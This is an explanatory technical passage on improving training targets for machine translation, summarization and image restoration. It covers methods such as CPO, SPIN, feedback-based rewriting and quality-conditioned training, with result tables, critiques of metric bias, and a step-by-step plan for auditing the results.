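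CPO simplifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO divides the model's probability for each output by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. CPO drops the frozen copy, which halves the memory needed. Xu and colleagues prove that the first part of CPO's loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on DPO's loss, but only for the case where the frozen copy is an ideal model that gives the preferred translation a probability of 1. Since most sentences have several good translations, the experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

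The researchers started from ALMA and tried three ways of training on the same data. The table gives average scores on WMT's 2021 and 2022 test sets.

| | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
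| Fine-tuned on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

Training ALMA on the highest-scoring translations instead of the references somewhat improved its translation into English and slightly worsened its translation out of English. One likely reason is that ALMA had apparently written 31% to 46% of those translations, and it could learn little from its own output.

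Most of CPO's lead over DPO comes from the imitation term. When Xu and colleagues added that term to DPO, its KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English rose from 82.07 to 84.74. The choice of rejected translations also mattered. When they replaced the rejected translations with damaged copies of the preferred ones, with words deleted or swapped, the XCOMET score out of English was 92.80, close to ALMA's starting score, apparently because a model learns little from rejecting mistakes it wouldn't make anyway.

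### Whether the translations improved or only their scores

Xu and colleagues used the same two metrics to choose the training pairs and to grade the result, so CPO may have taught ALMA to score well on those metrics rather than to translate better. They raise this objection themselves and give several replies.

First, they built the training pairs with one metric and graded the model with the other. For translation out of English, the KIWI-XXL score was 85.87 with pairs built using KIWI-XXL and 85.43 with pairs built using XCOMET. ALMA started at 82.66, so most of the gain doesn't depend on using the same metric twice. However, both metrics belong to the same family and may share biases. Scores also rose by about one point in each direction on BLEURT, a learned metric from outside that family that compares translations with the reference.

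Their second reply is that if CPO's gains came only from metric bias, fine-tuning and DPO should have produced them too, since they used the same data. This argument is weak. The other two methods may have changed the model less, and a method that learns more from its data will also learn more of the data's biases.

The BLEU score for translation from English fell from 31.9 to 27.0. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using BLEU. But the score could have fallen because the translations improved on their references or because they drifted toward what another metric scores highly.

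The best evidence that CPO improved the model's Chinese-to-English translation is a human test. Four bilingual speakers each rated ALMA's and the CPO-trained model's English translations of 100 Chinese sentences, shown in random order, on a scale from 0 to 6. ALMA averaged 4.86 and the CPO-trained model 5.16. The published win ratios count a tie as a win for both sides. With ties counted separately, the CPO-trained model won 37.5% of the comparisons, ALMA won 22.2%, and 40.3% were ties. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap over 400 sentences.

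The test did not include the references, GPT-4 or the model fine-tuned on the preferred translations, so it can't show that the new model beats human translators, or that CPO beats simply replacing the references. It also didn't cover translation out of English, where the references had done better. The researchers didn't report having people check the training pairs. A blind comparison of a few hundred preferred and rejected translations would have shown how often the metrics chose correctly.

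Xu and colleagues tried adding human preferences to the training data. Evaluators compared translations by Google Translate and GPT-4, and about 1,600 pairs had a clear winner. Adding these to the roughly 20,000 pairs chosen using metrics made little difference. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because there were many ties and the evaluators were somewhat biased. But they measured the effect with metrics, so they could have missed an improvement that only people would notice.

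### Rewriting answers with human feedback

Rewriting keeps most of an answer and fixes what is wrong with it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested this on a model's summaries of Reddit posts, not the Reddit users' own summaries. The posts came from the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues had used.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarized 100 posts. For each summary, a person noted what was wrong or missing, and InstructGPT used this feedback to write 20 new versions. The researchers then used a text-embedding model to select the version closest in meaning to the feedback. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected summaries and, for comparison, fine-tuned another copy on the original summaries.

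Evaluators ranked the results on 100 new posts, with ties counted as half a win:

| Summaries | Win rate against Reddit users |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on original summaries | 44% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on rewritten summaries | 51% |

The standard error of the last two figures is five percentage points, so the seven-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. In a direct comparison, the model trained on rewritten summaries won 57% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%.

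There is stronger evidence that rewriting improved the training answers themselves. Evaluators preferred the rewritten summaries to the originals 67% of the time (standard error three points). Against the Reddit users' summaries, the originals won 39% of comparisons and the rewritten ones won 54%. The models' win rates of 44% and 51% were fairly close to those of their training summaries, as one would expect from imitation.

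The feedback seems to have mattered, because 72% of the rewritten summaries included at least one of its points, compared with only 15% when InstructGPT had to improve its summaries without feedback. Adjudicators could write notes on a losing reference for the same purpose, for instance to point out which key point it leaves out.

A rewritten reference still needs checking against its source, since post-editing left slightly more major errors than translation from scratch in WMT26.

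### Training on enhanced images

Restoration researchers have mostly replaced photographs with enhanced versions. Most of the volunteers' labels in HGGT favored the enhanced versions, and Chen and colleagues used the labels to sort the enhanced versions into 63,583 positive targets and 2,514 negative ones. An input can have up to four positive targets, and training picks one at random each time.

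For negative targets, the researchers subtract a term from the loss, so the loss falls as the output moves away from the target. The term applies only to pixels where the negative target departs from the original photograph more erratically than the positive one does. These pixels are likely to contain false detail or excessive sharpening. Without this restriction, the model would also learn to avoid what the enhancement had got right. In one of the paper's examples, adding negative targets removed some false detail from the windows of a building.

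Chen and colleagues trained four super-resolution methods on HGGT's positive targets, and again on an older dataset of ordinary photographs. Training on HGGT improved two measures of visual difference from the target by 10% to 22%. The test favored HGGT training because the targets used for scoring were enhanced images made in the same way as the training targets. Even against those targets, pixel accuracy fell slightly for all four methods.

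They also ran a user study with 12 people who had not labeled the training images. Participants saw the two versions in random order and, for every method, preferred the model trained on HGGT in more than 80% of choices. This is good evidence that the outputs look better, but participants judged only visual quality, and the two datasets contained different photographs. HGGT also excluded smooth patches, which may explain part of the result.

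In *DIPNet*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on enhanced targets without human selection. They ran every training photograph through one large enhancement network and kept smooth areas too, arguing that manual selection makes results more pleasing but may not improve objective measures. Their model matched the pixel accuracy of a slightly larger competing model. They also changed the network and the training schedule, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

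Retraining every model on new targets takes a lot of compute. Ryou and colleagues instead trained one small network to turn the original targets into enhanced versions, then applied it to the outputs of existing restoration models. This works if those outputs resemble the original targets, including their flaws. The small network has 4.5 million parameters, compared with 15 to 116 million for the restoration models in the paper.

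| Deblurring or denoising model | Metric | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRevD (deblurring) | MUSIQ | 45.49 | 64.25 |
| AdaRevD (deblurring) | Q-Insight | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| AdaRevD (deblurring) | VisualQuality-R1 | 4.17 | 4.20 |
| Xformer (denoising) | MUSIQ | 22.57 | 35.68 |
| Xformer (denoising) | Q-Insight | 1.67 | 2.12 |
| Xformer (denoising) | VisualQuality-R1 | 1.08 | 1.32 |

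The researchers had tuned the targets on MUSIQ, so Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1, which use vision-language models, are more independent metrics. All three metrics improved clearly for denoising, but Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 barely changed for deblurring. The large MUSIQ gain for deblurring therefore probably overstates what a viewer would notice, although most of the 70 participants in a user study preferred the refined outputs.

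In a harder test, the researchers added extra blur or noise to the inputs. Refinement left pixel accuracy against the original targets level or raised it very slightly. But the outputs were so poor before refinement that this is little evidence of how refinement affects fine detail in a good restoration.

### Methods that always count the reference as the winner

Some training methods use preference pairs without asking which answer is better. The best known is SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced as a way to get more out of an existing dataset. The current model answers each prompt in the dataset, and training then makes the next version prefer the dataset's reference to that answer. The loss has the same form as DPO's:

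$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the reference, $y'$ is the current model $\pi_t$'s answer, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Several rounds of this process raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2.

SPIN relies on what Chen, Deng and colleagues call a persistent quality gap between the references and the model's answers. That was reasonable for their experiment because the references were UltraChat answers written by ChatGPT, a much stronger model than the one they trained.

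SPIN learns the wrong preference when the model's answer is better than the reference. If that happens on 58% of items, then 58% of the training pairs have the wrong winner. The SPIN paper proves that training reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the references. A model at the optimum wins exactly half its comparisons with the references, so a model that starts at 58% has to get worse to reach it.

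The paper's example pair shows how this can happen. The question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data, then names buses. The rejected answer says that 55% of commuters go by car. The exact percentage looks invented, but cars are the usual way to commute in most English cities outside London, so the rejected answer is probably right about the main point. Training on this pair rewards an honest admission of uncertainty, but it also rewards an answer that is probably wrong.

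Two papers from 2026 address other problems with SPIN. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports that the references in SPIN can get a higher reward than the model's answers and still be less probable. This can happen because the reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the previous round, not how high it is. The paper's variant of SPIN, trained on 50,000 references, scored 42.6 on average, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000 (42.0).

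In *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that preference pairs become noisy as the model's answers approach the references in quality. They train against several earlier versions of the model at once, and give a reference more weight when its probability has fallen. Their method still labels the dataset's answer as good and the model's as bad, so when the reference is the worse answer, the extra weight would push the model harder toward it.

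A more direct repair is to let the audit set the labels. Let $\Delta$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in SPIN's loss, and $p$ the probability that raters prefer the reference on this kind of input. A team could then minimize

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. SPIN is the case where $p$ is 1. If raters prefer the reference 42% of the time, the best $\Delta$ is about −0.32, a mild push toward the model's own answer. The value of $p$ should come from the relevant part of the dataset, because an overall average would mislabel both the professional references and the scraped ones.

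### Labeling targets by quality

Filtering out poor targets also discards any useful information they may contain. In *QualiTeacher*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep nearly all the targets and give the model a measure of each one's quality. They work on images degraded by snow, rain, haze, darkness or water. No clean versions of these images exist, so another model has to supply the training targets.

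Three reference-free metrics score each target, and the restoration network receives the combined score as an extra input. During training, the network learns how targets with a score of 4 differ from those with a score of 7. The researchers also add a preference loss that requires the output for a high score to be measurably better than the output for a low one. After training, they always set the input score to 7.

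On snow removal, giving the network the score raised its Q-Align rating from 3.85 to 4.00, and the other additions raised it to 4.03. Q-Align was not used in training. Fifteen people who didn't know which method had produced which picture also gave QualiTeacher the highest ratings on three tasks, but it led the best competitor by only 0.11 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In a more objective check, object-detection software did better on dark photographs brightened by QualiTeacher than on those brightened by competing methods, so the pictures had probably kept their content.

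Xiao and colleagues also found faint grids in a few restored pictures, which they traced to MUSIQ, one of the three metrics. They suspect that MUSIQ gives higher scores to sharp, repetitive textures because of the photographs it was trained on. When they replaced it with another metric, the grids disappeared, but scores on seven of the eight test metrics fell slightly and the eighth stayed the same. A team that relied on these scores would have kept the version with the grids.

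The same idea could work for text. A team could add the audit's rating of each reference (good, fair or poor) to its training prompt, then ask the trained model for good answers. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this, and the ratings would be only as reliable as the raters or metrics that produced them.

### Copied taste and lost variety

Every option except keeping the references makes the training data depend more on the judgment of whoever compared the answers. If raters like long answers, the preferred answers will be longer on average, and the model will learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. Before training, a team should compare the preferred and rejected answers on features such as length, formatting and stock phrases. If the preferred answers are 30% longer, the team can choose pairs of similar length or add pairs in which the raters preferred the shorter answer.

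A loss of variety is easier to miss. References by 50 writers contain many ways of saying the same thing, whereas one model's outputs tend to reuse a few. Preference training can narrow the range further. Xu and colleagues note that even their rejected translations may be high quality, so CPO sometimes makes a good wording less likely.

A single answer per input can't reveal this loss of variety. The team should draw perhaps ten answers to each of 100 inputs from both the old and new models, then compare how much each model's answers to the same input vary. Keeping the sound human references in the training data and allowing several targets per input, as HGGT does, both help preserve variety.

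### Auditing again after the change

The scores that guided a change can't show whether it worked, so the team needs a second audit. That audit should use new items, new raters and, for any automatic scoring, metrics that weren't used to choose the data.

1. Set aside the new items before changing anything. Nobody should filter, rewrite or train on them, and near-duplicates should stay out of the training set.
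2. Train a control model on the old references, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. Otherwise the new model may win only because it had more training.
3. Compare the new targets with the old ones blind. This shows whether the data improved, separately from whether the model learned from it.
4. Compare the new model with the control, and then with human answers, including some freshly written ones. Ask about fidelity separately from how the answer reads or looks.
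5. Have adjudicators count severe errors in all the sampled outputs, along with the flaw that prompted the change. If omissions were the reason for rewriting the references, the new model should make fewer of them.
6. Give some of the same comparisons to the original raters.

The last step helps measure how much the new model has copied the original raters' taste. If the original raters prefer the new model to the control 65% of the time and the new raters only 55%, much of the apparent gain may come from the original raters' particular preferences. The new raters should differ from the original group, for example by coming from another agency or having different training. They must not have supplied any of the preferences or feedback used to train the model.

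Comparing the two models directly takes far fewer ratings than comparing each with the references. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, the two fine-tuned models had win rates of 51% and 44% against human summaries. Reliably detecting a seven-point difference between two such win rates takes about 800 untied comparisons for each model, or 1,600 in total. Detecting a 57% win rate when the models are compared directly takes about 400, four times as many as the study had.

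The team should decide beforehand what result would make it keep the change. A reasonable rule is to keep it only if the new model wins significantly more than half of its comparisons with the control, without an increase in severe errors. If the new targets win their comparison but the new model doesn't, the data has improved and the training method is the more likely problem. If the new targets lose, the team should go back to the old references and find out why the first audit was wrong.
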